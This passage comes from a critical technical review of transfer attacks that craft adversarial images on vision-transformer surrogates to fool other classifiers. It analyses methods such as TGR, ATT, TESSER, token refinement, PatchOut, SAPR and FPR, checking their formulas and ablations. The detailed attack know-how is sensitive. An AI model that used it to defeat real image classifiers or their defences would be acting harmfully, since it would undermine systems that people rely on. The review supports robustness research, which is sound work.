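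TGR and GNS mean different things by "extreme", so this contradicts TGR less directly than it seems. TGR compares a token with other tokens in the same channel, while GNS compares a channel with other channels. The five-token channel from above has a mean absolute gradient of 0.342. In a layer with $\mu = 0.30$ and $\sigma = 0.10$, the threshold is 0.40, so GNS would classify the channel as mild despite its two outliers. It would then multiply each of the five entries by 0.99 or more, leaving even the outliers almost unchanged. The formula as printed would reduce an entry of exactly 0.30 to zero but leave an entry of −0.30 almost unchanged, because it subtracts an average of absolute values from a signed number. Zhu and colleagues do not explain why positive and negative gradients should be treated so differently.

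Their explanation of why mild gradients cause overfitting is also weak. They argue that very small gradients produce small update steps, which leave the attack oversensitive to small changes, but step size does not depend on gradient size. A version of the argument might work for the gradients inside the blocks, where size does matter, but they do not develop one.

The other half of the attack, High-Frequency Adaptation (HFA), changes the input. At each step the attacker makes 20 noisy copies of the current image and converts them to frequencies. The attacker multiplies these by random factors and by a mask that keeps the highest frequencies in full and only a quarter of the lowest, then converts the copies back to images. The average of the gradients for these 20 images sets the direction of the step. Zhu and colleagues chose high frequencies because their heat maps suggested that transformers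 focus on them more than convolutional networks do.

Their ablation, with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, averages success over 15 targets, including the surrogate itself:

| Attack | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 42.24 |
| GNS alone | 62.49 |
| HFA alone | 62.40 |
| Both | 73.20 |

TGR averages 62.6% over the same 15 targets in their main experiment. GNS alone therefore matches TGR almost exactly, and the full attack leads because of HFA, which requires 20 gradients per step instead of one. Five copies already give 72.1%, so the attacker can avoid most of that extra computation. Because TGR and GNS attribute the problem to opposite ends of the gradient range but reach almost the same success rate, the result doesn't support either diagnosis.

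The threshold also matters surprisingly little. With both parts switched on, raising $u$ from $-1$ to $1$ increases the average only from 71.5% to 73.2%, although under a normal distribution the share of channels that GNS treats as mild would grow from 16% to 84%. Either the channels with the mildest gradients produce nearly all of the benefit, or the benefit depends less on picking out mild gradients than Zhu and colleagues suppose.

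The experiments by Zhu and colleagues also show how much a baseline's results can vary between papers. For examples made on ViT-B/16, the momentum attack averages 49.7% on the seven other transformers, practically the same as in the paper by Zhang and colleagues. But PNA averages 57.3%, compared with 62.8% in the earlier paper, and TGR averages 75.3%, compared with 69.8%. TGR's lead over PNA is therefore 18 points instead of 7, even though both papers use the same surrogate and the same kind of images. PNA fooled the surrogate itself on only 94.0% of images in the later experiments, against 100% in the earlier ones, which suggests that Zhu and colleagues ran a weaker version of it.

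### Shrinking the outliers instead of deleting them

Ming and colleagues accept that the outliers cause overfitting but object to zeroing them. The largest token gradient may well belong to an important feature, and an attack that deletes it at every step may never disturb that feature. Their attack, Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT), instead shrinks the largest gradient by about half. In the five-token channel, this reduces 0.90 to 0.45, leaves the other gradients unchanged, and lowers the variance from 0.273 to 0.151. In the attention map, ATT shrinks the extreme entry's whole row and column in the same way.

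The exact factor depends on how the variance changes between layers:

$$\gamma + \lambda\left(1 - \sqrt{\Phi_l / \Phi_{l+1}}\right), \qquad \gamma = 0.5,\ \lambda = 0.01 .$$

$\Phi_l$ is the variance of the token gradients in layer $l$, and $\Phi_{l+1}$ is the variance in the layer that backpropagation has just left. If the variance grows from layer $l+1$ to layer $l$, the factor shrinks a little. Ming and colleagues prove the nearly obvious result that reducing the largest gradient lowers the variance whenever that gradient is far above the average. They concede that the link between lower variance and better transfer has no theoretical support.

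Their own experiments count against a simple link between variance and transfer. A larger $\lambda$ made the variance smoother from layer to layer, but smoother variance did not always improve transfer, and they settled on a small value. At that value the adaptive part has little effect. If the variance doubles between two layers, the factor is 0.496 instead of 0.5. Yet the adaptive rule beat a constant 0.5 on transformers by 0.7 to 3.0 points, depending on the surrogate, and it is hard to see why so small a correction should help that much.

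The direct test of shrinking extreme token gradients against zeroing them uses ATT with only its constant factor. The next table compares ATT's averages from this test with TGR's, calculated with and without the surrogate as a target.

| Surrogate | Shrinking by half (%) | TGR, surrogate left out (%) | TGR, surrogate included (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 72.5 | 69.8 | 73.6 |
| PiT-B | 81.4 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
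| CaiT-S/24 | 87.2 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| Visformer-S | 67.0 | 62.7 | 67.3 |

If Ming and colleagues left the surrogate out of these averages, as they did in their main results, shrinking beats zeroing by 2 to 4 points on every surrogate. If they included it, the two are level. This choice doesn't affect the averages for convolutional networks, where shrinking leads by 2 to 9 points. So the complaint that zeroing throws away useful information has some support, though less on transformers than ATT's overall results suggest.

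### The other parts of ATT

ATT also reduces the attention gradient. Ming and colleagues argue that attention is generic in shallow layers and specific to one model in deep layers. They therefore set the attention gradient to zero in the deepest blocks, which amounts to applying PNA only there. In the other blocks, they multiply the gradients of all three modules by further factors tuned for each surrogate.

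Zeroing the deep attention gradients adds very little. When Ming and colleagues varied the number of truncated blocks for each surrogate, attack success changed by less than one point on ViT-B/16 and PiT-B and by less than two on CaiT-S/24. Visformer-S did best with no truncation, which they attribute to its shallowness. One appendix table seems to show a much larger effect, with truncation alone reaching 67.8% on ViT-B/16, but its eight rows for that surrogate are identical to those in another table, which switches the attention, QKV and MLP modules on and off. The same results can't describe two different experiments, so neither table is reliable evidence about truncation.

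The third part changes which patches carry the perturbation. Wei and colleagues paired PNA with PatchOut, which applies the perturbation to a random subset of patches at each step. Ming and colleagues object that random choice can leave out important patches, and with only ten steps the attack may not recover. They score each patch with a heat map built from the gradients and features of the surrogate's second-to-last block. The attack still drops patches at random but keeps high-scoring ones more often. It keeps most patches at first and drops more in later steps.

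This guided version beat random PatchOut by 3.5 points on average when each was combined with the rest of ATT. The comparison may not be quite even, because Ming and colleagues tuned their method to discard at least as many patches as PatchOut, which they took to be 130, whereas Zhang and colleagues give 130 as the number of patches that PatchOut samples. If Zhang and colleagues mean the patches it keeps, PatchOut discards only 66 of 196, and the guided version may have been discarding about twice as many.

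### Scaling by the size of the token

TESSER takes the question of which gradients to trust away from the gradients themselves. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *TESSER*, object that TGR and ATT choose tokens by gradient alone and ignore what the tokens represent. They use the length of a token's vector as a sign of its importance, citing earlier work that connects long vectors with informative tokens. Let $\hat\alpha_i$ be the length of token $i$'s vector, rescaled so that the shortest in the layer is 0 and the longest is 1. TESSER multiplies the token's gradient by

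$$s_i = \gamma_{\text{base}} + \lambda(1 - \hat\alpha_i) .$$

TESSER's formula does the reverse of its stated aim, which is to strengthen the gradients of important tokens and suppress those of the background. For the attention module of ViT-B/16, Guesmi and Shafique set $\gamma_{\text{base}} = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, so the token with the longest vector gets a factor of 0.5 and the one with the shortest gets 0.9. The same formula appears in the method, the algorithm and the appendix. If the code follows it, TESSER succeeds by suppressing the tokens it is meant to favour, which would make it more like TGR than the paper suggests. If the code does something else, the paper has the formula the wrong way round.

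They also present a theorem that the scaling brings the surrogate's gradient closer to the target's. The proof assumes that the two models' gradients agree better on important tokens and that these tokens receive the larger scaling factors. The printed formula violates the second assumption, and the first is hard to interpret for a convolutional target, which has no tokens to compare.

The rest of TESSER borrows from ATT. It cuts the attention gradient in deep blocks and weakens each module by its own factor. It also blurs the perturbed image slightly before passing it to the surrogate, to discourage fine-grained noise. This lowers the share of high-frequency energy in the perturbation from 53–56% under ATT to 45–47%. In GNS-HFA, by contrast, HFA weakens the low frequencies in the surrogate's input. With stronger blur, TESSER's attack success on transformer targets fell two points with ViT-B/16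 as the surrogate and rose seven with Visformer-S. The gains were more consistent on convolutional networks.

The ablation in *TESSER* compares token scaling in one, two or all three modules. On transformers, the success rate is 49.9% with no scaling, 80.1% with scaling in the attention module alone and 86.88% with scaling in all three. But the 49.9% comes from the plain momentum attack, which also lacks blur, truncation and weakening. No row keeps those parts and removes only the scaling, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from scaling. Scaling more modules doesn't always help either, as adding the QKV layer to the attention module lowers the rate from 80.1% to 78.4%.

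### How much each rule gained

Ming and colleagues and Guesmi and Shafique reuse the figures that Zhang and colleagues published for the earlier attacks, so the results are easy to compare. However, Guesmi and Shafique's averages for TESSER include the surrogate at 100%, while those for the other attacks do not. The table corrects this by averaging every attack over only the seven other transformers, in per cent.

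| Surrogate | Momentum | Variance tuning | PNA | TGR | ATT | TESSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.9 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 69.8 | 77.4 | 80.8 |
| PiT-B | 36.7 | 51.1 | 63.9 | 78.7 | 85.9 | 90.1 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 70.1 | 76.2 | 79.2 | 84.8 | 91.2 | 93.4 |
| Visformer-S | 42.5 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 67.0 | 75.6 |

TGR beats variance tuning on all four surrogates, by 7 to 9 points on three of them and by 28 on PiT-B. ATT scores 4 to 8 points higher than TGR, and TESSER scores 2 to 9 points higher than ATT. After the correction, TESSER's average lead over ATT is 4.6 points, while Guesmi and Shafique report 7.2.

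The later attacks ATT and TESSER also use different settings for each surrogate, while TGR uses the same three factors and the same $k$ on all of them. Ming and colleagues chose the number of truncated blocks that gave the best success rate. If that rate was measured on the target models, as it seems to have been, the choice relied on information that a transfer attacker does not have. Part of the steady rise in success rate from TGR to TESSER may therefore come from tuning on the models used for testing.

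Ren and colleagues, who had no stake in TGR or PNA, found that the two attacks that suppress extreme gradients led PNA by only two to three points, compared with seven in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

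## The view that the surrogate's earlier blocks go unused

PNA, TGR and the attacks that followed them modify the gradient during backpropagation through the surrogate. An earlier attack by Naseer and colleagues changes where the gradient starts. Every block of a standard vision transformer outputs a class token, but an ordinary attack computes its loss from the last one alone. Naseer and colleagues argued that this leaves most of what the model has learned about the image unused, and that adversarial examples from vision transformers transfer badly because of the attack procedure rather than the models' features.

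The gradient of the ordinary loss passes through every block on its way to the image, so "unused" is a little too strong. But the ordinary loss does not require the earlier blocks' tokens to be misclassified. Suppose an attack on a picture of a dog makes the surrogate's classifier output "carpet" from the last class token, but the same classifier still outputs "dog" from the class tokens of blocks 8 to 10. The attack has succeeded on the surrogate by exploiting its last two blocks, and a target model that recognises dogs by features like those in block 9 may still classify the image correctly.

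### Self-ensemble

Naseer and colleagues turn the one surrogate into several. Because each block adds corrections to its input, the class token keeps the same length from the first block to the last, so the model's final normalisation and linear classifier $H$ can be applied to any of them without a new weight. If $c_k$ is the class token after block $k$, then

$$F_k(x) = H\,\mathrm{norm}(c_k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, n$$

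gives $n$ classifiers, twelve for a DeiT model. A ResNet doesn't allow this so easily, since its vectors grow from 256 numbers after the first stage to 2,048 after the last, and only the last fit the classifier.

The paper states the goal as fooling as many of these classifiers as possible:

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max F_k(x+\delta) \neq y\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

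The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if classifier $k$ gets the image wrong and 0 otherwise. Nobody can run a gradient attack on this sum, because it is a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack instead differentiates the summed cross-entropy loss,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} J(F_k(x+\delta), y) .$$

One forward and one backward pass give the gradient of the whole sum, so self-ensemble takes little more computation than the momentum attack and much less than variance tuning.

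The two objectives differ most for a classifier that is wrong from the start. It already contributes its full 1 to the indicator sum, so the attacker has nothing left to gain there. Its cross-entropy loss can still grow, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the correct class's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The size of this gradient is therefore largest where $p$ is smallest. Suppose that three of the classifiers give a clean image the following probabilities:

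| Classifier | Probability of the correct class | Already wrong? | Cross-entropy loss | Gradient at the correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After block 4 | 0.001 | Yes | 6.91 | −0.999 |
| After block 9 | 0.60 | No | 0.51 | −0.40 |
| After block 12 | 0.95 | No | 0.05 | −0.05 |

At the first step, the loss at block 4 has a gradient 20 times as large as the loss at block 12, although the classifier at block 4 already gives the correct class almost no probability. The imbalance shrinks once the attack starts to fool the later classifiers, because their probabilities for the correct class fall and their gradients approach −1 too. It is also unclear how much of the imbalance reaches the image, because the gradient from block 12 passes back through eight more blocks than the gradient from block 4, and Zhang and colleagues found that gradient variance increases along the way.

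### The early classifiers barely work

Many of the twelve classifiers are like the one at block 4. Naseer and colleagues measured each classifier's accuracy on ImageNet and found that those at blocks 1 to 6 of the DeiT models classify almost nothing correctly. Half of the ensemble is therefore useless for classification, and the attacker is in effect attacking about six models. These six also overlap, since the classifier at block 9 contains every block that the one at block 8 uses. An ordinary ensemble attack, by contrast, uses several separately trained networks, and *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) also adds altered copies of each transformer.

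The low accuracy has two possible causes. The early class tokens may hold little information about the object, since they have passed through only a few blocks. Or they may hold that information in a form the classifier can't use, because the classifier was trained only on the last block's class token. In the second case, a small learned adapter between each block and the classifier should help.

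### Token refinement

Naseer and colleagues built such an adapter, which also draws on the patch tokens. For each block, a refinement module does the following:

1. It arranges the 196 patch tokens in their original 14 × 14 grid and passes them through a convolutional block with a skip connection.
2. It averages the result over the grid, which leaves one vector as long as a class token.
3. It passes the block's class token through a linear layer.
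4. It adds the two vectors and gives the sum to the shared classifier.

In symbols, with $P_k$ for the patch tokens, $R_k$ for the convolutional block and $L_k$ for the linear layer, and leaving out the normalisation, the classifier receives

$$t_k = L_k\,c_k + \mathrm{mean}\left(R_k(P_k)\right)$$

instead of $c_k$. The attack then maximises the same summed loss as before.

Training takes one pass over the ImageNet training set, about 1.28 million images, and updates only the refinement modules. The original weights stay frozen, so the blocks compute exactly what they did before. Training raised the accuracy of the intermediate classifiers. The gain must therefore come from information that was already in the blocks' tokens but that the shared classifier could not use.

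### What each part gained

The clearest figures are for the momentum attack with ResNet-152 as the target. They give success rates in per cent on 5,000 images.

| Surrogate | Momentum attack | With self-ensemble | With self-ensemble and refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (5 million parameters) | 45.56 | 45.58 | 54.02 |
| DeiT-B (86 million parameters) | 44.66 | 54.30 | 70.18 |

Self-ensemble changed the DeiT-T result by only 0.02 points, which is one image. On DeiT-B it gained 9.6 points, enough to match MNASNet as a surrogate for the same target. Both models have useless early classifiers, so these can't explain why only DeiT-B gained. The difference presumably lies in blocks 7 to 12.

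Refinement, which trains new layers to use the earlier class tokens, added 8.4 points on DeiT-T and 15.9 on DeiT-B. That is nearly all of the gain on the small model and about three fifths on the large one. The original explanation, that attackers ignore these tokens, therefore accounts for only the smaller part of the improvement.

Surrogate size made almost no difference under the plain momentum attack, but DeiT-B was 8.7 points better than DeiT-T with self-ensemble and 16.2 points better with refinement. This is good evidence that the larger model had learned useful features that the standard attack didn't use. But the refinement modules grow with the model. DeiT-B's tokens are four times as long as DeiT-T's, so a linear layer on them has 16 times as many weights, and DeiT-B therefore also received more newly trained capacity. Self-ensemble doesn't have this problem, and its advantage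 from size is about half as large.

Adding input diversity to the momentum attack brought the unmodified DeiT-T to within two points of the refined DeiT-B against ResNet-152. An attacker who only wanted to fool ResNet-152 could therefore have done nearly as well with the smallest model and no training. An attacker can also use both techniques together, because input diversity alters the image and refinement alters the model.

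It is also unclear whether refinement helps by reaching the earlier blocks or simply by making a better surrogate. Fine-tuning a surrogate to improve transfer also helps with convolutional networks, which have no class tokens. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the Distribution Relevant Attack fine-tunes ResNet-50 so that its gradients follow the distribution of the images in each class. Its success rate was 96.8% on VGG-16 and 75.3% on a vision transformer, compared with 57.9% and 14.5% for the momentum attack on the ordinary ResNet-50. That training is quite different from token refinement, so these results are only a reason for caution. A cleaner test would be to apply the refined modules at the last block alone, with the ordinary loss, and measure how much of the 70.18% remained.

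Naseer and colleagues also tried their examples on two models that do not classify images: DETR, an object detector that uses a transformer, and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, whose attention maps outline the main object well enough to segment it. Refined examples reduced DETR's detection precision and the quality of DINO's segmentation more than ordinary ones did, even though the attack used only a classification loss. The DETR result is more informative about transfer across architectures, because the standard DETR extracts its features with a ResNet before the transformer, while DINO's smaller models share their architecture with DeiT-S.

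### Transformers without enough class tokens

Wei and colleagues raised two objections when they introduced PNA. First, many vision transformers have too few class tokens to build an ensemble. CaiT inserts its class token only in the last layers, and PiT-B and Visformer-S have few class tokens or none. Second, refinement needs the ImageNet training set and takes a long time to train, which they considered unfair to attacks that use only the pretrained model. They therefore tested self-ensemble without refinement.

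They added it to the plain iterative attack, without momentum, and averaged the success rates over four surrogates: ViT-B/16, PiT-B, CaiT-S/24 and Visformer-S. When the target was one of the four, they averaged over the other three.

| Target | Type | Iterative attack (%) | With self-ensemble (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 33.53 | 45.23 | +11.70 |
| ConViT-B | Transformer | 35.30 | 46.03 | +10.73 |
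| CaiT-S/24 | Transformer | 22.63 | 31.40 | +8.77 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 20.77 | 29.05 | +8.28 |
| TNT-S | Transformer | 32.13 | 37.87 | +5.74 |
| Visformer-S | Hybrid | 22.70 | 24.90 | +2.20 |
| LeViT-256 | Hybrid | 20.45 | 21.73 | +1.28 |
| PiT-B | Hybrid | 22.17 | 21.25 | −0.92 |
| Inception-v4 | Convolutional | 14.77 | 16.47 | +1.70 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | Convolutional | 11.82 | 12.63 | +0.81 |
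| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 17.88 | 18.40 | +0.52 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Convolutional | 12.40 | 12.33 | −0.07 |

The gain on convolutional networks averages only 0.7 points. Wei and colleagues attribute this to missing class tokens, and self-ensemble does reduce to the ordinary attack when a surrogate has only one usable class token. Averaging over four surrogates could therefore hide a real gain on ViT-B/16, the only one with a class token in every block. But that gain can't be large, because if the other three surrogates gained nothing, ViT-B/16 would have gained about 2 points on Inception-v3 and an average of about 3 across the four convolutional networks.

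The results on transformers don't fit the explanation either. When ViT-B/16 is the target, none of the surrogates has a class token in every block, but self-ensemble still gains 8.3 points. When PiT-B is the target, ViT-B/16 is among the surrogates, but self-ensemble loses 0.9 points. The gains correlate much better with the kind of target. Self-ensemble gains between 6 and 12 points on every transformer without convolution or pooling stages, and 2 points or less on everything else, apart from Visformer-S at 2.2. Fooling more class tokens seems to produce perturbations that work on other plain transformers, rather than on image classifiers in general.

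This does less damage to Naseer and colleagues than it may seem to. Their own figures show self-ensemble failing on ResNet-152 when DeiT-T is the surrogate, and the test by Wei and colleagues excluded the part that did most of the work. It does sit awkwardly with the 9.6 points that self-ensemble gained on DeiT-B. The two experiments differ in the surrogate and in the use of momentum, and either might matter. Momentum was in any case far more valuable in the experiments of Wei and colleagues. It raised the average success rate from 26.2% to 49.1% on the transformers and hybrids, where self-ensemble reached 32.2%, and from 14.2% to 35.6% on the convolutional networks, where self-ensemble reached 15.0%. (The paper also prints 49.10% and 35.63% as results for ViT-B/16 alone, but they match the averages over all four surrogates to the last digit, so the label is probably a mistake.)

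The usual reply to the objection about class tokens is that averaged patch tokens can replace them, since every block has patch tokens and Swin already classifies images from their average. This is simple for CaiT, whose patch tokens have the same length throughout. It is harder for Swin, PiT and Visformer, which lengthen their tokens from one stage to the next, so the shared classifier fits only the last stage. The attacker would have to train a projection for each earlier stage. Even for CaiT, a classifier trained on class tokens may work poorly on averaged patch tokens. The reply therefore answers the objection about class tokens by relying more on training, which Wei and colleagues also objected to.

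The training requirement is a minor obstacle for an attacker who uses a public ImageNet model, because they can usually download ImageNet too. They need only one pass over it, and can then use the refined surrogate for any number of images. The requirement is a bigger obstacle if the surrogate's training data are private. It is also a problem for comparisons between attacks, because a refined DeiT is no longer the model that the other attacks use.

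### Whether the convolution explains the gain on convolutional targets

In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, self-ensemble alone helps little against convolutional networks, while refinement brings large gains on ResNet-152. These gains may come from the convolution that refinement adds to the surrogate. An ordinary vision transformer has no built-in preference for relations between neighbouring patches. Once a convolution has processed the patch tokens, the loss depends partly on local patterns, and a perturbation that disrupts those patterns might transfer better to a convolutional network.

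This is a conjecture, and the figures above also allow other explanations. Refinement improved the intermediate classifiers, added the patch tokens to the loss and introduced the convolution all at once, and any of these changes could have produced the gain. DeiT-B gained 9.6 points on ResNet-152 from self-ensemble, which uses no convolution. The convolution also comes late in the computation. It works on a grid whose cells each cover 16 × 16 pixels, so a 3 × 3 filter would span 48 × 48 pixels, whereas the first layers of a ResNet respond to edges and textures a few pixels wide. If convolutional networks are vulnerable mainly through such fine patterns, a convolution over patch tokens wouldn't add much.

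One result in the 2026 benchmark may support the other side. The refined method roughly matches TGR on the convolutional targets but trails it on PiT, Visformer and Swin, as one would expect if the convolution had shifted the perturbation towards convolutional features. However, the two attacks run on different surrogates in that benchmark.

One could test the conjecture directly by replacing the convolutional block with a small MLP that processes each patch token separately, with about the same number of weights and the same training. The refined classifiers would still use the patch tokens but could no longer combine neighbouring ones. If the gain on ResNet-152 shrank while the gain on other transformers stayed the same, the convolution would be responsible. If both gains survived, they would come from the extra training or the patch tokens.

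## The view that the attack overfits one fixed network

Token refinement gives the attacker new layers, but all ten gradients still come from one network that never changes. On the fourth view, this is the mistake. The perturbation can then overfit accidents of that one computation, such as one head attending strongly to one patch. The remedy is to change the surrogate a little, at random, before each gradient. If $f_\theta$ is the surrogate after the random change $\theta$, the attacker looks for

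$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[J(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

In practice each step uses one fresh draw of $\theta$, and momentum does the averaging.

On this view, varying any part of the transformer, whether the patches, the attention or the MLP, should improve transfer until the altered network no longer recognises the image and its gradients become useless. The idea is not specific to transformers. Ghost networks applied dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, to convolutional surrogates. FAUG, one of the attacks that Wang and colleagues review, adds random noise to the surrogate's intermediate features.

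In *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy barely changed when they removed up to half of its patch tokens or zeroed up to half of its attention weights. Accuracy also stayed high when they removed 30% to 50% of the attention heads or MLP units. An attacker can therefore derive many different networks from one set of weights, most of which will still classify the image correctly.

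### Perturbing only some of the patches

PatchOut, which Wei and colleagues paired with PNA, draws 130 of the 196 patches at each step and applies the perturbation to those patches only. The surrogate still receives a whole image, with the other 66 patches in their clean form. The loss is $J(f(x + M \odot \delta), y)$, where the mask $M$ is 1 on the drawn patches and 0 elsewhere. The finished example carries the perturbation on every patch. (Since 130 is the number of patches PatchOut keeps, ATT's guided version did discard about twice as many in the comparison between the two.)

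Wei and colleagues motivated the method with a small experiment. They optimised a perturbation on ten random patches, then on another ten, and stacked the results. For the same number of updates, the stacked perturbations transferred better to seven other transformers than perturbations optimised on the whole image.

Ten patches per step would be far too few for a ten-step attack, because about 59% of the patches would never receive an update. Of the seven patch counts tested, from 10 to 196 per step, 130 gave the highest success. At 196 patches, the method becomes the plain iterative attack.

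Even when PatchOut samples 130 patches per step, it limits how far pixels can move. A masked patch doesn't affect the loss, so its gradient is zero and its pixels don't change in that step. The average patch is sampled in 6.6 of the ten steps. With a step size of 1.6, its colour values can move by only about 10.6 of the permitted 16, even if their gradients never change sign.

### What the L2 term adds

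The complete attack of Wei and colleagues maximises

$$J(f(x + M \odot \delta), y) + \lambda \|\delta\|_2 , \qquad \lambda = 0.1 .$$

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so the second term rewards a perturbation that uses more of its budget. The term comes from work on convolutional networks. *Measuring the Transferability of $\ell_\infty$ Attacks by the $\ell_2$ Norm* (2021) compared seven attacks on four surrogates and nine targets. Under the same limit per colour value, attacks that reached a larger L2 distance transferred better, and increasing the distance steadily improved transfer. With the distance fixed, all seven attacks transferred about equally well. This complicates comparisons throughout the literature on transfer, since one attack may beat another merely by using more of the same budget.

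In combination with PatchOut, the L2 term also keeps masked pixels moving, an effect that Wei and colleagues do not discuss. Its gradient at colour value $i$ is $\lambda \delta_i / \|\delta\|_2$, which is only about 0.00026 if all values have changed by the same amount. In a masked patch, however, it is the only gradient, and the sign step discards its size, so the pixel takes another full step in the direction it has already moved. (The printed algorithm omits the sign function, but the attack builds on the iterative attack, which has one.) Once PatchOut has drawn a patch for the first time, its pixels move at every later step, and the average reach rises from 10.6 to about 15.2 of the permitted 16. The L2 term thus repairs the main weakness of PatchOut by continuing past movements, much as momentum would.

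The ablation fits this account. It gives average success rates in per cent for examples made on ViT-B/16, without momentum.

| Parts in use | Other vision transformers | Normally trained convolutional networks | Convolutional networks trained to resist attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.97 | 10.63 | 5.50 |
| PatchOut | 34.92 | 12.55 | 7.07 |
| L2 term | 37.79 | 16.55 | 10.00 |
| PNA | 42.47 | 18.75 | 10.97 |
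| PatchOut and L2 term | 48.82 | 24.55 | 14.67 |
| L2 term and PNA | 49.69 | 22.36 | 13.54 |
| All three | 59.15 | 36.23 | 23.87 |

By itself, PatchOut gains 8 points on transformers and only 1.9 on normally trained convolutional networks. The L2 term, which involves no randomness, gains more on both. But on convolutional networks, PatchOut adds 8 points when the L2 term is already in use, and nearly 14 when both the L2 term and PNA are. PatchOut's measured gain therefore depends heavily on the order in which the parts are added, especially for convolutional targets. The table has no row for PatchOut and PNA without the L2 term, which would show whether PatchOut needs the L2 term in particular or gains from being combined with any other part.

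Based on how I understand the mechanism, I would also expect small perturbations to weaken PatchOut on its own, but Wei and colleagues do not report the L2 size of any perturbations. Until someone compares the methods at equal L2 size, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from diverse patches and how much from filling the perturbation budget.

### Shuffling the tokens

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Restructure Embedded Patches*, propose SAPR, an attack that randomly shuffles the tokens entering attention layers. At each forward pass, SAPR draws a random number $p$ for every attention layer and shuffles that layer's input tokens if $p$ is at most a threshold $\mathcal{P}$. Zhou and colleagues argue that shuffling gives attention more diverse connections between patches and so keeps the perturbation from overfitting a few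 of them.

This can't be quite right for a standard vision transformer, because attention has no sense of order. Let $R$ be the matrix that reorders the tokens. The queries, keys and values become $RQ$, $RK$ and $RV$, and the output is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{RQK^TR^T}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)RV = R\,A\,R^T R\,V = R\,(AV) .$$

These are the same vectors as before in a different order, and every patch has attended to exactly the same patches. The shuffle matters only because the skip connection adds the tokens in their original order. Each token then keeps its own content but receives the correction that attention computed for some other token. SAPR is better described as delivering the attention part's output to the wrong addresses. (Swin is an exception, since it adds a term for relative position to its scores.)

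The amount of shuffling is also unclear. Zhou and colleagues write that $p$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, although they call it a probability. At their threshold of 0.15 for ViT-B/16, about two of the twelve layers would shuffle their tokens in each pass if $p$ were uniform between 0 and 1, and nearly seven would if it were normal. With a normal $p$, even a threshold of zero would shuffle tokens in half the layers.

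The gains are large whatever the exact dose. The table gives the 50-step momentum attack's average success rate on nine targets (convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-only networks).

| Surrogate | Threshold | Momentum (%) | With SAPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2T-ViT-24 | 0.5 | 24.08 | 43.12 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.15 | 20.02 | 35.53 |
| DeiT-S | 0.3 | 27.34 | 53.10 |
| Swin-L | 0.3 | 10.04 | 22.11 |

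The baseline is unusually weak. Transferred from ViT-B/16, the momentum attack fooled ResNet-50 on 12.2% of images here, compared with 39.4% in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. They used ten steps, while the attack here used fifty. The two image sets differ, but the extra steps on one fixed network would probably cause more overfitting, which leaves more for SAPR to remove.

Attack success rises and then falls as the threshold grows, and thresholds between 0.15 and 0.45 work well for most surrogates. Against VGG-16, SAPR beat self-ensemble on every surrogate except the plain ViT models, and combining the two methods beat using either alone.

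### Scrambled attention maps and remembered tokens

Ren and colleagues first tried removing whole attention blocks at random while making the adversarial examples. Removing a few improved transfer to thirteen targets, but removing many made it worse. They considered this method too crude because it discards everything the removed blocks compute, so they developed Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR), which has two parts.

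The random part, Attention Map Diversification (AMD), is the step mentioned earlier that multiplies the attention map by random numbers and applies a second softmax:

$$A' = \mathrm{softmax}(A \odot M), \qquad M_{ij} \sim U(1-d,\, 1+d) .$$

For ViT-B, $d$ is 25, so the factors range from −24 to 26. Ren and colleagues call AMD moderate, but the arithmetic gives a more mixed picture:

- If a token spreads its attention evenly, every weight is 1/197. The products lie between −0.12 and 0.13, and the second softmax turns them back into nearly equal weights, all within about 13% of 1/197.
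- If a token gives half its attention to one other token, that token's product lies anywhere between −12 and 13. In about 31% of draws it ends up with more than half of the row. In 48% it ends up with less than an even share.

AMD therefore leaves diffuse attention diffuse but alters concentrated attention unpredictably. This is a severe change, and Ren and colleagues apply it only in blocks 0, 1, 4, 9 and 11, counting from zero. Applying it in all twelve reduced the success rate to 34.1% on transformers and 47.0% on convolutional networks, below that of the plain momentum attack.

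The other part, Momentum Token Embedding (MTE), acts on the output $E_t$ of every attention and MLP part at step $t$:

$$\hat{E}_t = \eta\,\hat{E}_{t-1} + s\,E_t , \qquad \eta = 0.3,\; s = 0.8 \text{ for ViT-B.}$$

The surrogate passes on 0.8 of its current output plus 0.24 of the previous step's, 0.072 of the one before, and so on. MTE draws no random numbers, but it does make the surrogate differ from step to step, because its outputs depend on earlier versions of the image. It presumably also helps by changing the gradient. The remembered part is constant at the current step, so the gradient through the attention and MLP parts shrinks to 0.8 of its size, while the gradient through the skip paths is not reduced. The skip gradient method deliberately does much the same.

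The ablation with ViT-B as the surrogate gives averages over six other transformers and six convolutional networks.

| Attack on ViT-B | Transformers (%) | Convolutional networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 51.6 | 50.2 |
| Momentum with dropout in the same five blocks | 55.8 | 58.9 |
| Momentum with AMD | 82.1 | 78.4 |
| Momentum with MTE | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| Momentum with both (FPR) | 84.7 | 83.8 |

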